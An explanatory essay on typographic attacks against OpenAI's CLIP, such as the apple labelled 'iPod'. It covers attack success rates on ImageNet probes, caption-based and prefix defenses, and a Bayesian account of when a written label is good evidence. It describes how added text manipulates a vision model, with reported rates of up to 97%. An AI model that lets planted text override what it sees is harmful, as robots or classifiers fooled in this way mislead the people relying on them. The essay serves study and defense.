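# Is a Model That Calls a Labelled Apple an "iPod" Making a Mistake? Typographic Attacks, Evidence and Abstraction

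## How CLIP came to call an apple an iPod

A typographic attack adds written words to a scene or an image so that a vision model answers according to the words instead of the object shown. In the best-known example, from March 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a piece of paper with the handwritten word "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple. They ran a photograph of it through CLIP, a model they had trained on images and captions from the web and announced two months earlier. CLIP classified the bare apple as a Granny Smith and the apple with the paper as an iPod. OpenAI presented this as a failure in the way the model abstracts. Others replied that the word "iPod" in a photograph is a fair reason to answer "iPod", at least to the question CLIP had to answer. The dispute is partly about what counts as a mistake for such a model, and partly about how to describe the parts of it that respond both to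 a thing and to its written name.

OpenAI printed percentages beside its two photographs. Readers who commented on Boing Boing's *OpenAI discovers its visual AI can be fooled by written notes* noticed that the bare apple scored 0.4% for "iPod". They also noticed that CLIP gave the iPod a higher score than it had given the apple, which Gizmodo reported at the time too. AutoGluon's *Zero-Shot Image Classification with CLIP*, a later tutorial for a machine-learning library, is a better source for a complete set of numbers. It reruns the test on a CLIP model with OpenAI's two photographs and six labels: Granny Smith, iPod, library, pizza, toaster and dough. The bare apple scores 99.85% for Granny Smith and 0.13% for iPod. With the paper on it, the apple scores 97.56% for iPod and 2.43% for Granny Smith.

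In the rerun, the model's percentage for the bare apple is slightly higher than its percentage for the "iPod", the reverse of what readers saw in 2021. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a CLIP percentage depends on the list of labels and the version of the model, and it means something narrower than "the probability that this is an iPod".

### From captions to categories

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs from the web (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

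The training works by contrast. The researchers take a batch of N images with their N captions and compute a vector for each. They then measure how well every image fits every caption, which gives an N-by-N grid of scores. The score is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a batch of N pairs, N cells of the grid pair an image with its own caption, and the other N² − N pair an image with another image's caption. A batch of four pairs therefore has four matches and twelve mismatches. Training adjusts both networks, batch after batch, to raise the scores of the matches and lower the rest.

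In this procedure, the right caption for a picture is the one that came with it, whether it describes the object photographed or repeats a word on a sign in the background. Captions that repeat visible words are common on the web. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, attributes the success of typographic attacks to captions that echo the words in a picture instead of describing its content. A network that can read those words can match such captions better, and CLIP learned to read them without anyone setting out to teach it. According to the credits of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), the technical article behind OpenAI's announcement of the apple example, CLIP's developer, Alec Radford, was the first to notice that the model was learning to read, and then suggested studying typographic attacks.

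CLIP represents each image as a single vector. In the version that Goh and colleagues examined most closely, the last step of the image encoder pools the whole picture and discards its spatial layout, so an apple and a note end up in the same list of numbers. The list may well carry traces of both, but its format has no separate places for the object and the writing on it.

To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes down some categories. OpenAI's January 2021 announcement, *CLIP*, presented this as the model's main advantage, since it needs no further training. This is called zero-shot classification. The text encoder turns each category into a vector, usually inside a short template because a single word can be ambiguous ("crane" can mean a bird or a machine). OpenVINO, a toolkit for running such models, uses "This is a photo of a" followed by the label. The image encoder then turns the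 image into a vector, and the answer is the category whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it. The method works well on ordinary photographs. AutoGluon cites 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. This matches the original ResNet-50, an earlier network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images, none of which CLIP had used.

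The percentages come from a last step, the softmax. If s(k) is the image's similarity to label k, and a is a multiplier, then the share of label k on a list of n labels is

p(k) = exp(a·s(k)) / [exp(a·s(1)) + … + exp(a·s(n))]

Zero-shot classification is a forced choice because the shares always add up to 100%. CLIP cannot return "none of these" or "two of these" unless the user has put such an entry on the list. AutoGluon's figures show how much the result depends on that list. If the user removed "iPod" from the six labels, the other five shares would grow in proportion to total 100%, and CLIP would classify the apple with the paper on it as a Granny Smith at 99.7%, even though the photograph and its vector had not changed.

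The ratio between two labels' scores, unlike the percentages themselves, does not depend on the rest of the list. For the bare apple, Granny Smith scores about 795 times as high as iPod. With the paper, iPod scores about 40 times as high as Granny Smith, so the paper shifted the odds between them by a factor of roughly 32,000. Yet the underlying similarities are close together. Radford and colleagues let the multiplier a grow during training up to a ceiling of 100, and at that ceiling odds of 40 to 1 correspond to a gap in cosine similarity of less than 0.04. Because the softmax magnifies small differences, a score of 97.56% means that one caption fitted a little better than five others, and it should not be read as near-certainty that an iPod is present.

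### The test on ImageNet

To measure how often the attack works beyond the single apple, Goh and colleagues automated it. They took 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, which is used for testing rather than training, and overlaid a word on each image eight times. They used the same font and the same eight arbitrarily chosen positions for every image. An attack succeeded if the model's top answer changed to the target category, so images the model had already put in that category did not count. Without the added text, the model classified 74.2% of the images correctly.

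The example picture shows a chihuahua. Without text, CLIP's top answer was Chihuahua at only 17.5%, followed by Miniature Pinscher at 14.3% and several other small dogs. With "pizza" written across the picture, the top answer was pizza at 83.7%, and Chihuahua fell to 1.5%. Other foods also ranked highly, with pretzel at 2%, broccoli at 1.2% and hot dog at 0.6%. None of these words looks much like "pizza", so the text seems to have moved the image's vector toward food in general, not only toward one string of letters.

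The success rates that Goh and colleagues reported come from linear probes, another way of getting categories out of CLIP. To build a linear probe, a researcher passes labelled photographs through the image encoder, without changing the model, and records the internal activations each photograph produces. A simple statistical model then learns one weight per activation for every category, so that the weighted sum is high for photographs in that category and low for the others. A new image is assigned to the category with the highest sum.

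A linear probe uses nearly the same arithmetic as zero-shot classification, since both compute a score as a weighted sum of the image's numbers. In zero-shot classification, the text encoder computes the weights from the wording of the label, so a new label gives new weights at once. A linear probe's weights are learned from photographs that people have sorted by hand, and they stay fixed. The probe therefore involves no caption, and if it was trained on ImageNet, the right answer during training was the category of the depicted object.

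| Text on the image | Category aimed at | Pixels changed | Success rate, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

With 1,000 categories, a model that answered at random would choose the target for about one image in a thousand, so even the weakest of these attacks is very strong. Goh and colleagues put the success rate of their best attacks at 97%. Three of the four texts in the table are not the category's name or any part of it, so the image encoder does more with writing than match its spelling to the name. For example, the text for "waste container" was "trash", and the text for a cat was "meow".

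The effect of the dollar signs is easiest to follow by looking inside the model. A neuron in a network like CLIP is a unit that outputs one number for each image. A feature is a property of the input that a neuron, or a direction in the space of all activations, tracks. Goh and colleagues also trained a sparse probe, which used only three neurons per category on average. It was a poor classifier (the right category was among its top five answers 56.4% of the time), but it had few enough weights to inspect one by one. For "piggy bank", as Gizmodo described it, the probe combines a finance neuron with one for dolls and toys. The finance neuron responds to pictures of piggy banks, and OpenAI found that it also responds to a string of dollar signs. Dollar signs drawn over a poodle raise the neuron's output, which raises the sum for "piggy bank", and the poodle is classified as a piggy bank.

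Goh and colleagues chose attack words that worked, so the rates in the table show what a good attack achieves, and the average word may do much worse. They found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking through CLIP's neurons for ones that seemed sensitive to particular text, and "shark", "pizza" and "iPod" by a brute-force search through ImageNet's short category names. Eight copies of a word are also a heavier intervention than one note on one apple. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) later used the same eight positions in a broader survey of 579 attack texts on OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart of CLIP. It separately counted the images whose answer changed to any incorrect label and those whose answer changed to the attack word itself. The 2021 test counted only the second kind as successes.

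Outsiders could check the effect almost immediately because OpenAI had publicly released smaller CLIP models. In *Reading Isn't Believing*, Noever and Noever (2021) wrote "bee" on a picture of a Granny Smith apple, and the model answered "bee" with more than 98% confidence. They summarized the model's behavior as a tendency to "read first, look later". *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of typographic attacks on household robots, credits a version of this phrase to Goh and colleagues instead.

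The phrase is also too strong for the Noevers' own results. A small "bike" written on a picture of a Model T Ford lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its answer, while "mountain bike" and "oxcart" in larger letters did change it. CLIP answered "meat loaf" when those words were written on an empty crossword grid, but when the background was full of other words, it did so only if they were in a large font. For one picture of a garden spider with writing in its web, CLIP still chose the spider, at 81%. In another trial, the word "beetle", which was not on the list of categories, produced the answer "bee", which suggests that spelling sometimes matters after all. All of these are single pictures, so they give no rates. They do show that the image and the text both influence the answer, and that size and clutter affect which has more influence. That is hard to reconcile with a model that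 ignores the rest of the image once it has found a word.

### Two accounts of the apple

OpenAI discussed the attacks under the heading "Fallacies of abstraction". CLIP does unusually well on test sets of sketches, cartoons and even statues of familiar objects, and OpenAI's explanation was that its highest layers organise images by loose ideas more than by appearance. Some neurons in those layers respond alike to photographs, drawings and written names of one subject. On this account, because the same neuron fires for a spider and for the word "spider", later steps have little information to distinguish them, and a word can stand in for the thing it names. OpenAI called the behaviour reductive and the resulting classifications "absurd". It also suspected that there were subtler cases, in which CLIP oversimplifies a common pattern and then overgeneralises from it. The finance neuron is good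 evidence for OpenAI's account in the case of piggy banks, but weaker evidence in the case of the apple, because one neuron that ignores the difference between a thing and its name does not show that the whole vector has lost it.

The reply, which Rohin Shah made in his *Alignment Newsletter* and the writer Gwern Branwen pressed further in a comment, is that the word "attack" gives the attackers too much credit. CLIP received a picture containing an apple and a word, and a list on which no entry mentioned both. OpenAI had trained it to match pictures with captions, and on the web the words in a picture often appear in its caption. "iPod" may therefore be the better guess, and a model that ignored large, legible writing would be worse at the task it was trained for. If there is a fault here, it lies with whoever wrote the list. This account fits the zero-shot apple very well, and CLIP's 99.7%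 for Granny Smith once "iPod" is off the list supports it. It fits the linear probes less well. There the model was not matching images with captions, the training labels named depicted objects, and the word "trash" still caused 95.4% of the pictures to be classified as waste containers. A defender of CLIP can answer that ImageNet's photographs presumably contain few misleading signs, so the probe never had a chance to learn to discount them. But that answer explains why the probe was wrong, and so concedes that it was.

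## What would make the answer a mistake

Someone who calls CLIP's answer "iPod" a mistake could mean that it is false, because nothing in the photograph is an iPod. They could mean that it is unreasonable, because the photograph better supports another answer on the list. Or they could mean that the system is malfunctioning, because it does not do what OpenAI trained it to do, or what somebody has deployed it to do.

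A weather forecast can be open to any one of these charges without the others. Suppose a careful forecaster with good readings predicts a dry day, and it rains. The forecast was false, but the evidence supported it and nothing in the forecaster's method had broken down. Now suppose a hotel manager sets the lobby screen to show "Sunny tomorrow" every evening. One evening the barometer is falling and every forecaster in the region expects rain, yet the next day is sunny. The screen's message was true and the screen worked as the manager intended, but the prediction was unreasonable. Finally, suppose the computer at a weather office crashes overnight and resends yesterday's forecast of dry weather. All the new readings also point to dry weather, and the day stays dry. The forecast was true and well supported, but the computer malfunctioned.

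Critics of CLIP have tended not to separate the charges of falsehood, unreasonableness and malfunction. Noever and Noever wrote of fooling the model into "false or absurd classifications", although many false answers are not absurd. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* uses the heading "Fallacies of abstraction", which is a different complaint from saying that an apple is not an iPod. A fallacy is a fault in reasoning, and a fallacious argument can have a true conclusion. CLIP's defenders have mostly answered the charges of unreasonableness and malfunction. Whether they can answer the charge of falsehood depends on which question CLIP was answering.

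### Two questions about one photograph

"What object is this?" and "Which caption goes with this picture?" usually have the same answer. For the bare apple, "Granny Smith" answers both. Once the paper note is added, the answers differ. If the question is about the object, "iPod" is false, because the photograph shows an apple and a piece of paper.

It is less obvious what would make an answer to the caption question true. During training, the right caption for a picture was the one that came with it from the web. OpenAI's photograph had no caption, so there was nothing to check the answer against. The nearest sensible version of the question is which text on the list would most likely accompany such a photograph. An answer to that can be well or badly supported, but inspecting the apple would not settle it.

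The answer "iPod" is also ambiguous. Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. The sentence "Boston is a port" uses the word "Boston" to refer to a city, while "'Boston' has six letters" mentions the word itself. A one-word caption does not show which its writer is doing, so "iPod" under a photograph could describe a music player in the picture or repeat a word visible there. For the apple with the note, "iPod" is false as a description of the object but accurate as a report of the writing.

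An experiment in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) suggests that CLIP's text encoder mixes the two uses together. The experiment used CLIP to steer an image generator towards pictures that CLIP scored as good matches for a given word. For "peas", "corn" and "flower", the pictures showed the vegetable or the flower, and often the written word as well. Adding a prefix designed to protect against typographic attacks turned the lettering into nonsense strings, but the pictures still showed the right things. So without the prefix, CLIP scores a picture of the written word "peas" as a fairly good match for "peas", and the prompt has to be changed to separate the vegetable from its name.

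### The argument that CLIP answered properly

Gwern raised the use-mention distinction in an online chat run by EleutherAI, an open research group. On 7 March 2021, three days after OpenAI published its findings, a Twitter thread applied the distinction to CLIP. Put together with what Shah wrote in his newsletter, the defence runs as follows:

1. OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with the captions that came with them.
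2. A photograph with a large "iPod" label is more likely to have the caption "iPod" than the caption "Granny Smith".
3. No candidate on the list described an apple with a note on it.
4. When a list forces a choice, the proper answer is the candidate that best fits the task the system learned.
5. So "iPod" was the proper answer.

The premises about training and about the list are true. The argument depends mostly on the claim about which caption is more likely, which the thread's author offered as common sense, without counting any captions. The claim is modest, though, because it requires only that "iPod" be a more likely caption for such an odd photograph than "Granny Smith", even if "iPod" is itself unlikely. Judging how good a sign a written label is in general requires evidence about real pictures.

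The premise about forced choices limits the conclusion. Its standard is the training task, so it can show at most that, by that standard, "iPod" was reasonable and CLIP was not malfunctioning. Anyone who asked what the object was still received a false answer, however well CLIP did at the task it had learned.

The wording of the candidate captions is also a problem for the defence. In a comment on the Alignment Newsletter, Gwern noted that CLIP's developers recommend templates such as "A photograph of a" for ambiguous labels. The caption "a photograph of an iPod" describes the object as an iPod rather than just mentioning the word, so a person who put it under OpenAI's apple would be wrong. A user who adds the template has at least partly asked about the object, and if CLIP still scores "iPod" highest, it is harder to blame only whoever wrote the list. The defender has to argue that the extra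 words don't move the caption's vector far enough from that of the bare word. That may well be right, but it is a limitation of CLIP.

### What CLIP "knows"

Shah's claim in Alignment Newsletter issue 142 was more cautious than the five-step argument. He disliked the phrase "typographic adversarial attack" because it suggests that CLIP "is dumb and making an elementary mistake". He imagined CLIP completing the caption "an image of ???" with one of ImageNet's categories. He thought it quite possible that CLIP "knows" that the picture shows a Granny Smith with a piece of paper on it, but that the format left it no way to give that answer. He therefore warned that the evidence then available was too weak to say that CLIP "thinks it is looking at an iPod".

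People do sometimes describe a classifier as if it had beliefs. In *Pixels still beat text*, a blog post that Shah summarised in the same issue, Fort wrote that if a photograph of a dog has a sticker spelling "bird" on it, the classifier becomes convinced that "it is actually looking at a bird". Fort had observed a change in which caption scored highest. Inferring from that what the classifier is convinced of requires a separate argument.

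Shah's point about knowledge is also separate from the argument that "iPod" was the proper answer. A model whose image vector had lost every trace of the apple could still answer the caption question properly by choosing the likelier caption, without "knowing" about the apple at all. A model could also keep full information about the apple and the note and still pick the less likely caption.

Gwern went further than Shah. He commented that the problem had "already been solved" and that these were attacks only on the most generous interpretation, since CLIP "does know the difference". He thought its ability to read was to its credit. He linked to the Twitter thread and to a video by Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine-learning research and had announced a "SUPER EASY fix". Shah accepted the correction. In his draft summary for the next Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that better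 captions significantly reduce the errors, which demonstrates that CLIP does "know" it is looking at an apple with a piece of paper on it. The wording had changed from "quite possible" to "demonstrating" within a week, on the evidence of a handful of experiments with captions.

### Captions that mention the writing

The reasoning behind those experiments is sound. The list of captions doesn't affect the image's vector, so if new captions lead to a better answer, the information behind that answer must already have been in the vector.

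The thread's author looked for a list of candidates that distinguished more explicitly between a thing and its name, and found one that seemed to work with ViT-B-32, one of the smaller CLIP models, on a small set of pictures. They wondered whether the wording was overfitted to paintings, texts and symbols, and asked readers for examples of other kinds. They also conceded, "Embarrassingly, this actually doesn't work for every adversarial example in the CLIP blogpost," and guessed that the technique would do better with larger CLIP models and better wording. So the problem had not "already been solved" in March 2021. The author had tried wordings on pictures they could see until one worked on most of them, which shows that the list matters but not how much.

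There is also a question about what a success would prove. Consider a deliberately crude model in which the vector of a picture is the sum of the things in it, and the vector of a caption is the sum of the things it names. Say that the picture contains "iPod" with strength 1 and "Granny Smith" with strength 0.5, and that these two ingredients are at right angles to each other. The cosine similarities are then:

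| Caption | Similarity to the picture |
|---|---|
| Granny Smith | 0.45 |
| iPod | 0.89 |
| a Granny Smith with the word "iPod" on it | 0.95 |
| an iPod with the words "Granny Smith" on it | 0.95 |

The accurate caption names both the apple and the word, so in this model it scores higher than "iPod" whenever the apple's trace is more than about 41% (exactly √2 − 1) as strong as the word's. But the reversed caption, with an iPod as the object and the fruit's name as the writing, scores just as high, because the model does not record which was the object and which was the word. CLIP is more complicated than this, and the calculation shows only that the accurate caption could outscore "iPod" even in a model without that information. A proper test of whether CLIP recognizes an apple with a note would therefore include the reversed caption among the options.

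In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment, printing the name of a wrong category on each of 500 random ImageNet images. CLIP first chose between two captions, "an image of" the right category and "an image of" the printed one. The researchers then added two more captions, one for each category, that described the object "with a word" written on top of it and included the printed word. Adding these captions improved results by 30% for the smaller of two CLIP models and by 58% for the larger.

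The bigger model gained more, which fits the guess in the Twitter thread, but it may also have had more room to improve. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, by a team at Boston University, found that the larger of the CLIP-type models it compared were more vulnerable to added text, and attributed this to larger models being better at reading.

The result is impressive, but the test conditions made the task easier for CLIP. Cheng and colleagues built the captions from the correct category and the printed word, which they already knew, so CLIP only had to choose between two objects. Somebody with an unfamiliar photograph would have to read the writing first and then put it into a caption for every category on the list. The test also left out the reversed caption, "an iPod with the word 'apple'". The alternative to "an apple with the word 'iPod'" was instead "an iPod with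 the word 'iPod'", which doesn't mention an apple, and even the crude model above could tell those two captions apart.

The heat maps in the same work are better evidence that CLIP distinguishes the object from the writing. Cheng and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that contribute most to a particular score. For a picture of a cat with the word "dog" on it, the maps highlighted the cat's face for captions containing "cat" and the lettering for captions containing "dog". Changing the caption's wording from "an image of" to "the word" shifted the highlighted area towards the lettering. CLIP seems somewhat sensitive to the difference between using a word and mentioning it, although the maps cover only a few pictures.

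Cheng and colleagues described these shifts as the captions guiding the vision encoder's attention. This cannot be literally true of CLIP, because its vision encoder does not receive the caption. Only the score being explained changes from one map to the next. They also concluded that "CLIP itself is not flawed" and that its vision encoder can extract complete information. Their experiments support the weaker claim that the image vector often holds enough information about the object for the right caption to score highest.

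### When the accurate caption is on the list

*Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* used a harder test. The Boston team searched a large collection of web images for additions that nobody could predict from the category's name. They found about 87,000 candidates: pieces of text, logos with text, and logos without text. They kept the ones that most reliably pushed a model towards a chosen answer. The text often resembled that answer without matching it, such as "senors" for "Senior" or "J^P^N" for "Japan". Each addition was about a tenth of the size of the image. The team counted a success only if the model still gave the right answer when they covered the same spot with a blank patch, which rules out the addition having worked by hiding something important.

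As a defence, *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* describes the added text or logo in the caption. Its conference slides give the example of an image of an adult person "with the word 'Senton' on the top left". Logos have no wording to repeat, so the researchers used a captioning model to describe them. For example, it described a yellow sign with a hazard symbol by its colour and shape.

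These descriptions reduced the attacks' success rate by up to 15%, a moderate improvement against attacks that had succeeded up to 90% of the time without a description. Added text remained the most effective kind of addition even when the caption mentioned it, and logos without text showed the smallest reduction. The distinction between use and mention is of little help with these logos, since a model that associates a red and white logo with Japan isn't confusing a word with the thing it names.

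The comparison with Cheng and colleagues is imperfect, because the Boston team chose their additions for their strength and tested them on other tasks, such as guessing a person's age or the model of an aircraft. The result still matters for the argument that CLIP answered properly, which relied on there being no candidate that described both the object and the note. Here the list contained such a candidate and many of the attacks still worked, so the blame no longer obviously falls on the list's author.

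A defender can appeal to the training task. CLIP learned from the captions people write on the web, and few people write captions like "an image of an adult person with the word 'Senton' on the top left", so an accurate caption may still be an unlikely one. The Boston researchers also observe that web captions often describe what is present in a picture rather than what is important. This defence is consistent, but it implies that CLIP can rank an inaccurate caption above an accurate one and still be doing what OpenAI trained it to do. Someone who accepts it can deny that CLIP is malfunctioning, but has to give up the idea that its answers are descriptions.

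### When the labels name objects

Linear probes pose a more serious problem for the defence because they involve no captions and their training labels name objects, so the question is unambiguous. Goh and colleagues report in their notes on author contributions that they confirmed typographic attacks with both linear probes and zero-shot classification. When the word "trash" makes a probe classify a photograph of something else as a "waste container", the probe has given a false answer to a question about the object, and nobody can reply that it was choosing a caption.

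The usual reply is that the researchers fitted the probes to photographs in which any writing agreed with the object. If the activations that respond to the word "trash" were high only for pictures of waste containers, the probe did best on those examples by treating these activations as a sign of waste containers.

A model trained on labelled photographs may learn to use a kind of writing as a sign of a kind of object if the two often appear together. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* describes earlier research which found that Chinese characters often appear in ImageNet's pictures of cartons, and that models classify other images with Chinese characters as cartons. The affected models include ResNet-50, which learned from ImageNet's labels and not from captions. So training on object labels does not by itself teach a model to ignore writing.

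The reply works better for some of OpenAI's attacks than for others. Real waste containers sometimes have "trash" written on them, but it is unlikely that many of ImageNet's piggy banks were pictured with a row of dollar signs, so the probe's association between the two probably came from CLIP's finance neuron. For this attack, the fault lies at least partly in the features the probe received from CLIP, which is close to OpenAI's original complaint about abstraction.

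A further experiment would help show how much of the error is due to CLIP and how much to the probe. Researchers could leave CLIP unchanged and train a new probe on photographs with misleading words on them, still labelled by object. If the new probe named the objects correctly in similar new photographs, the information must have been available in CLIP's activations, and the old probe had not learned to use it. There is some reason to expect at least partial success. Goh and colleagues mention neurons that respond to letter patterns such as "-ing" and not to meanings, and a probe could use these neurons as a sign that some of the other activity comes from writing. If the new probe failed, the case that CLIP itself is at fault would be much stronger, at least as far as simple probes can show.

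Either way, the answer is still false. The reply gives some support to the view that the answer was reasonable, since a probe whose training photographs contained only accurate labels had no evidence that labels can mislead. The reply doesn't settle whether the probe was malfunctioning, which depends on what its job was. If the job was to sort photographs like the ones in its training set, the probe was working normally and the altered pictures fell outside its job, but if the job was to name objects in photographs, it failed.

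### What deployment changes

When someone uses CLIP in a product, its output may have to meet a standard that was not part of its training. *Not What You Asked For* is about household robots that handle objects. A person who asks such a robot for an apple wants the fruit. If a label on some other object sends the robot to the wrong place, it is malfunctioning as a household robot, even if its CLIP model is matching pictures and captions as well as it did in training. The paper also cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models, which lost an average of 26% in accuracy when real photographs contained misleading text.

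It would be unfair to blame only the users who misunderstand CLIP. OpenAI promoted the model as a ready-made image classifier, so developers had good reason to expect it to name objects. The Shah and Gwern defence uses the training captions to explain why it sometimes doesn't, but that is little help to someone whose robot has picked up the wrong thing.

Other users want CLIP to read text. A person who searches a photo archive for a street sign, or for a brand name on a box, relies on it to match a typed word with the same word in a picture. *Dyslexify* (2025) lets users choose between these uses by finding the components that make CLIP sensitive to text and suppressing them while the model runs, without retraining. According to OpenTrain's *Dyslexify* page, the developers recommend the resulting "dyslexic" models for safety-critical work in which the risk of manipulation through text outweighs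 the usefulness of reading. Such a model would be a reasonable choice for a robot that has to fetch an apple, but the person looking for street signs would be better off with the original.

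## When a written label is good evidence

CLIP's defenders treat the word "iPod" in a photograph as evidence. Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how strong that evidence is, and the arithmetic is easiest with odds. Suppose two hypotheses compete. The prior odds are the odds between them before some piece of evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Then

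posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a kitchen tin is labelled "sugar" and, before reading the label, we thought sugar and flour equally likely. If the household writes "sugar" on 60% of its sugar tins, and 1% of its flour tins are old sugar tins that nobody relabelled, the word is 60 times as probable on a tin of sugar as on a tin of flour. The odds of sugar are then 60 to 1, a probability of about 98%. Labelling every sugar tin would raise the odds only to 100 to 1, while cutting the stale labels on flour from 1% to 0.1% would raise them to 600 to 1. A label is strong evidence mostly because it rarely appears on the wrong thing. Further evidence, such as a taste of the contents, multiplies the odds again, provided its likelihood ratio is calculated for tins labelled "sugar".

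### What an ideal CLIP would compute

In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), van den Oord, Li and Vinyals derived the score that a contrastive model would learn if its training went perfectly. Their models picked out the real continuation of a recording or an image from random alternatives, but the argument also applies to captions.

Take an image x and a batch of N captions. One caption came with the image, so it follows p(y|x), the distribution of captions that accompany such an image. The other N − 1 follow p(y), the distribution of captions in general. If caption i is the match, the probability of getting this batch is p(y(i)|x) times the p(y) of every other caption. Each caption is equally likely to be the match beforehand, so the probability that it is caption i equals that product divided by the sum of all N such products. Dividing top and bottom by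 p(y(1)) × … × p(y(N)) leaves

P(caption i is the match) = r(i) / [r(1) + … + r(N)], where r(i) = p(y(i)|x) / p(y(i))

The model estimates the same probability with a softmax over its scores g, which in CLIP are the cosine similarities times the multiplier. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the share that the model gives to the real match. On average, this loss is lowest when the model's shares equal the true probabilities, which requires exp(g) to be proportional to r. Since p(y|x) is p(x, y)/p(x), the ideal score is

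g(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] + constant

The fraction compares how often the image and the caption occur together with how often they would if captions were assigned at random. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, which does not depend on batch size. When CLIP trains only to pick the right caption for an image, the constant can vary from image to image. But CLIP also trains to pick the right image for a caption, and the two directions together make the constant the same for all pairs. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) states the result for this two-way loss.

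To turn the ideal model into a classifier, replace the batch with a user's list of n captions. The fraction also equals p(x|y)/p(x), and p(x) is the same for every caption on the list, so it cancels in the softmax:

share of caption k = p(x|y(k)) / [p(x|y(1)) + … + p(x|y(n))]

A caption's share is its Bayesian posterior probability for someone who thought all n captions equally likely before seeing the picture, so the ratio between two captions' shares is the picture's likelihood ratio for them. On this reading, the AutoGluon figures mean that the bare apple favoured "Granny Smith" over "iPod" by about 795 to 1 and that the note moved the odds towards "iPod" by a factor of roughly 32,000.

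Given this derivation, the defence of CLIP also needs a small correction. The original argument was that "iPod" was the more likely caption for OpenAI's photograph, but an ideal contrastive model doesn't rank captions by how likely they are, because it divides out how common each one is. Suppose "iPod" is a hundred times more common as a caption on the web than "Granny Smith", and a picture is 50 times more typical of those captioned "Granny Smith" than of those captioned "iPod". "iPod" is then the more likely caption by 2 to 1, but the ideal model still chooses "Granny Smith". The defence should therefore be that a photograph like OpenAI's is more typical of pictures captioned "iPod" than of pictures captioned "Granny Smith". For a picture with a large "iPod" label, that seems at least as plausible as the original claim.

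### Where the real model departs from this

The real CLIP can only approximate the ideal scores. Uesaka and colleagues point out that a table of similarities built from vectors of d numbers has a rank (the number of independent patterns in the table) of at most d, or d + 1 with the constant. The true table for N images and N captions may have a rank as high as N, and N runs to hundreds of millions. Training also may not find the best available solution. Each training step compares a pair only with the mismatched pairs in the batch, and *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2026) notes that these give an empirical average instead of the true one.

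Some writers describe contrastive training in terms of mutual information, which is the average of the log ratio over all pairs. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) presents CLIP's loss as a way to raise a lower bound on mutual information. But Ryu, Yeddanapudi and Xu (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that the one-directional loss is not a valid estimator of that average. Adding an extra "anchor" class made their estimates much more accurate but did not improve results on later tasks. They conclude that the benefit comes from learning the ratios themselves. The apple case also depends on the ratios rather than their average.

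A more practical problem is that some captions score high whatever the image shows. *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (2023) reports this for captions containing words frequent in the training data, and corrects it by subtracting each caption's average score over a wide range of web images. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Vision Models by Label-Free Prompt Distribution Learning and Bias Correcting* (2024) also finds that zero-shot scores reflect the label frequencies of the training data, which the ideal model would have divided out. According to *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (2026), CLIP scores some names too low, such as an aircraft variant without its manufacturer. But a bias toward "iPod" cannot explain the apple result, because it would apply equally to the photographs with and without the note and so cancel out of the factor of 32,000.

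The percentages need adjusting too. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, chosen using pictures with known answers so that, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) proposes reusing one such number for new lists of labels. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) found that, after temperature scaling, zero-shot CLIP was better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy, including fine-tuned versions of CLIP. This is encouraging for ordinary photographs, but a model can be right 80% of the time on average and still be badly wrong about a rare kind of picture, such as an apple with "iPod" written on it.

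### One label and two questions

The same label can be strong enough evidence to decide one question but not another. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that "apple" and "iPod" start out equally likely, and that the written word "iPod" favours the answer "iPod" by 20,000 to 1, whether the question is about the caption or the object.

| Invented evidence | Which caption? | Which object? |
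|---|---|---|
| The word "iPod" | 20,000 to 1 for iPod | 20,000 to 1 for iPod |
| The look of the fruit | 1,000 to 1 for Granny Smith | 5,000,000 to 1 for apple |
| Combined odds | 20 to 1 for iPod | 250 to 1 for apple |
| Probability of iPod | 95% | 0.4% |

The fruit counts for less on the caption question because people write captions about many things besides the main object in view. A picture captioned "iPod" might well contain an apple, if only because Apple made iPods. An iPod that looks exactly like a whole apple in plain view is much less likely, since somebody would have had to disguise it very well. The two invented caption figures are in the same range as the ratios from the AutoGluon rerun. The object figure has no such support, but "apple" is the better answer as long as that figure is above 20,000 to 1.

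It would be right to go by the label on both questions if the object's appearance revealed little about what it was. A closed cardboard box of the right size, for example, looks hardly more likely to hold an iPod than anything else that would fit. If the same word were written on the box, it would be the best evidence in the picture and should decide the answer almost alone.

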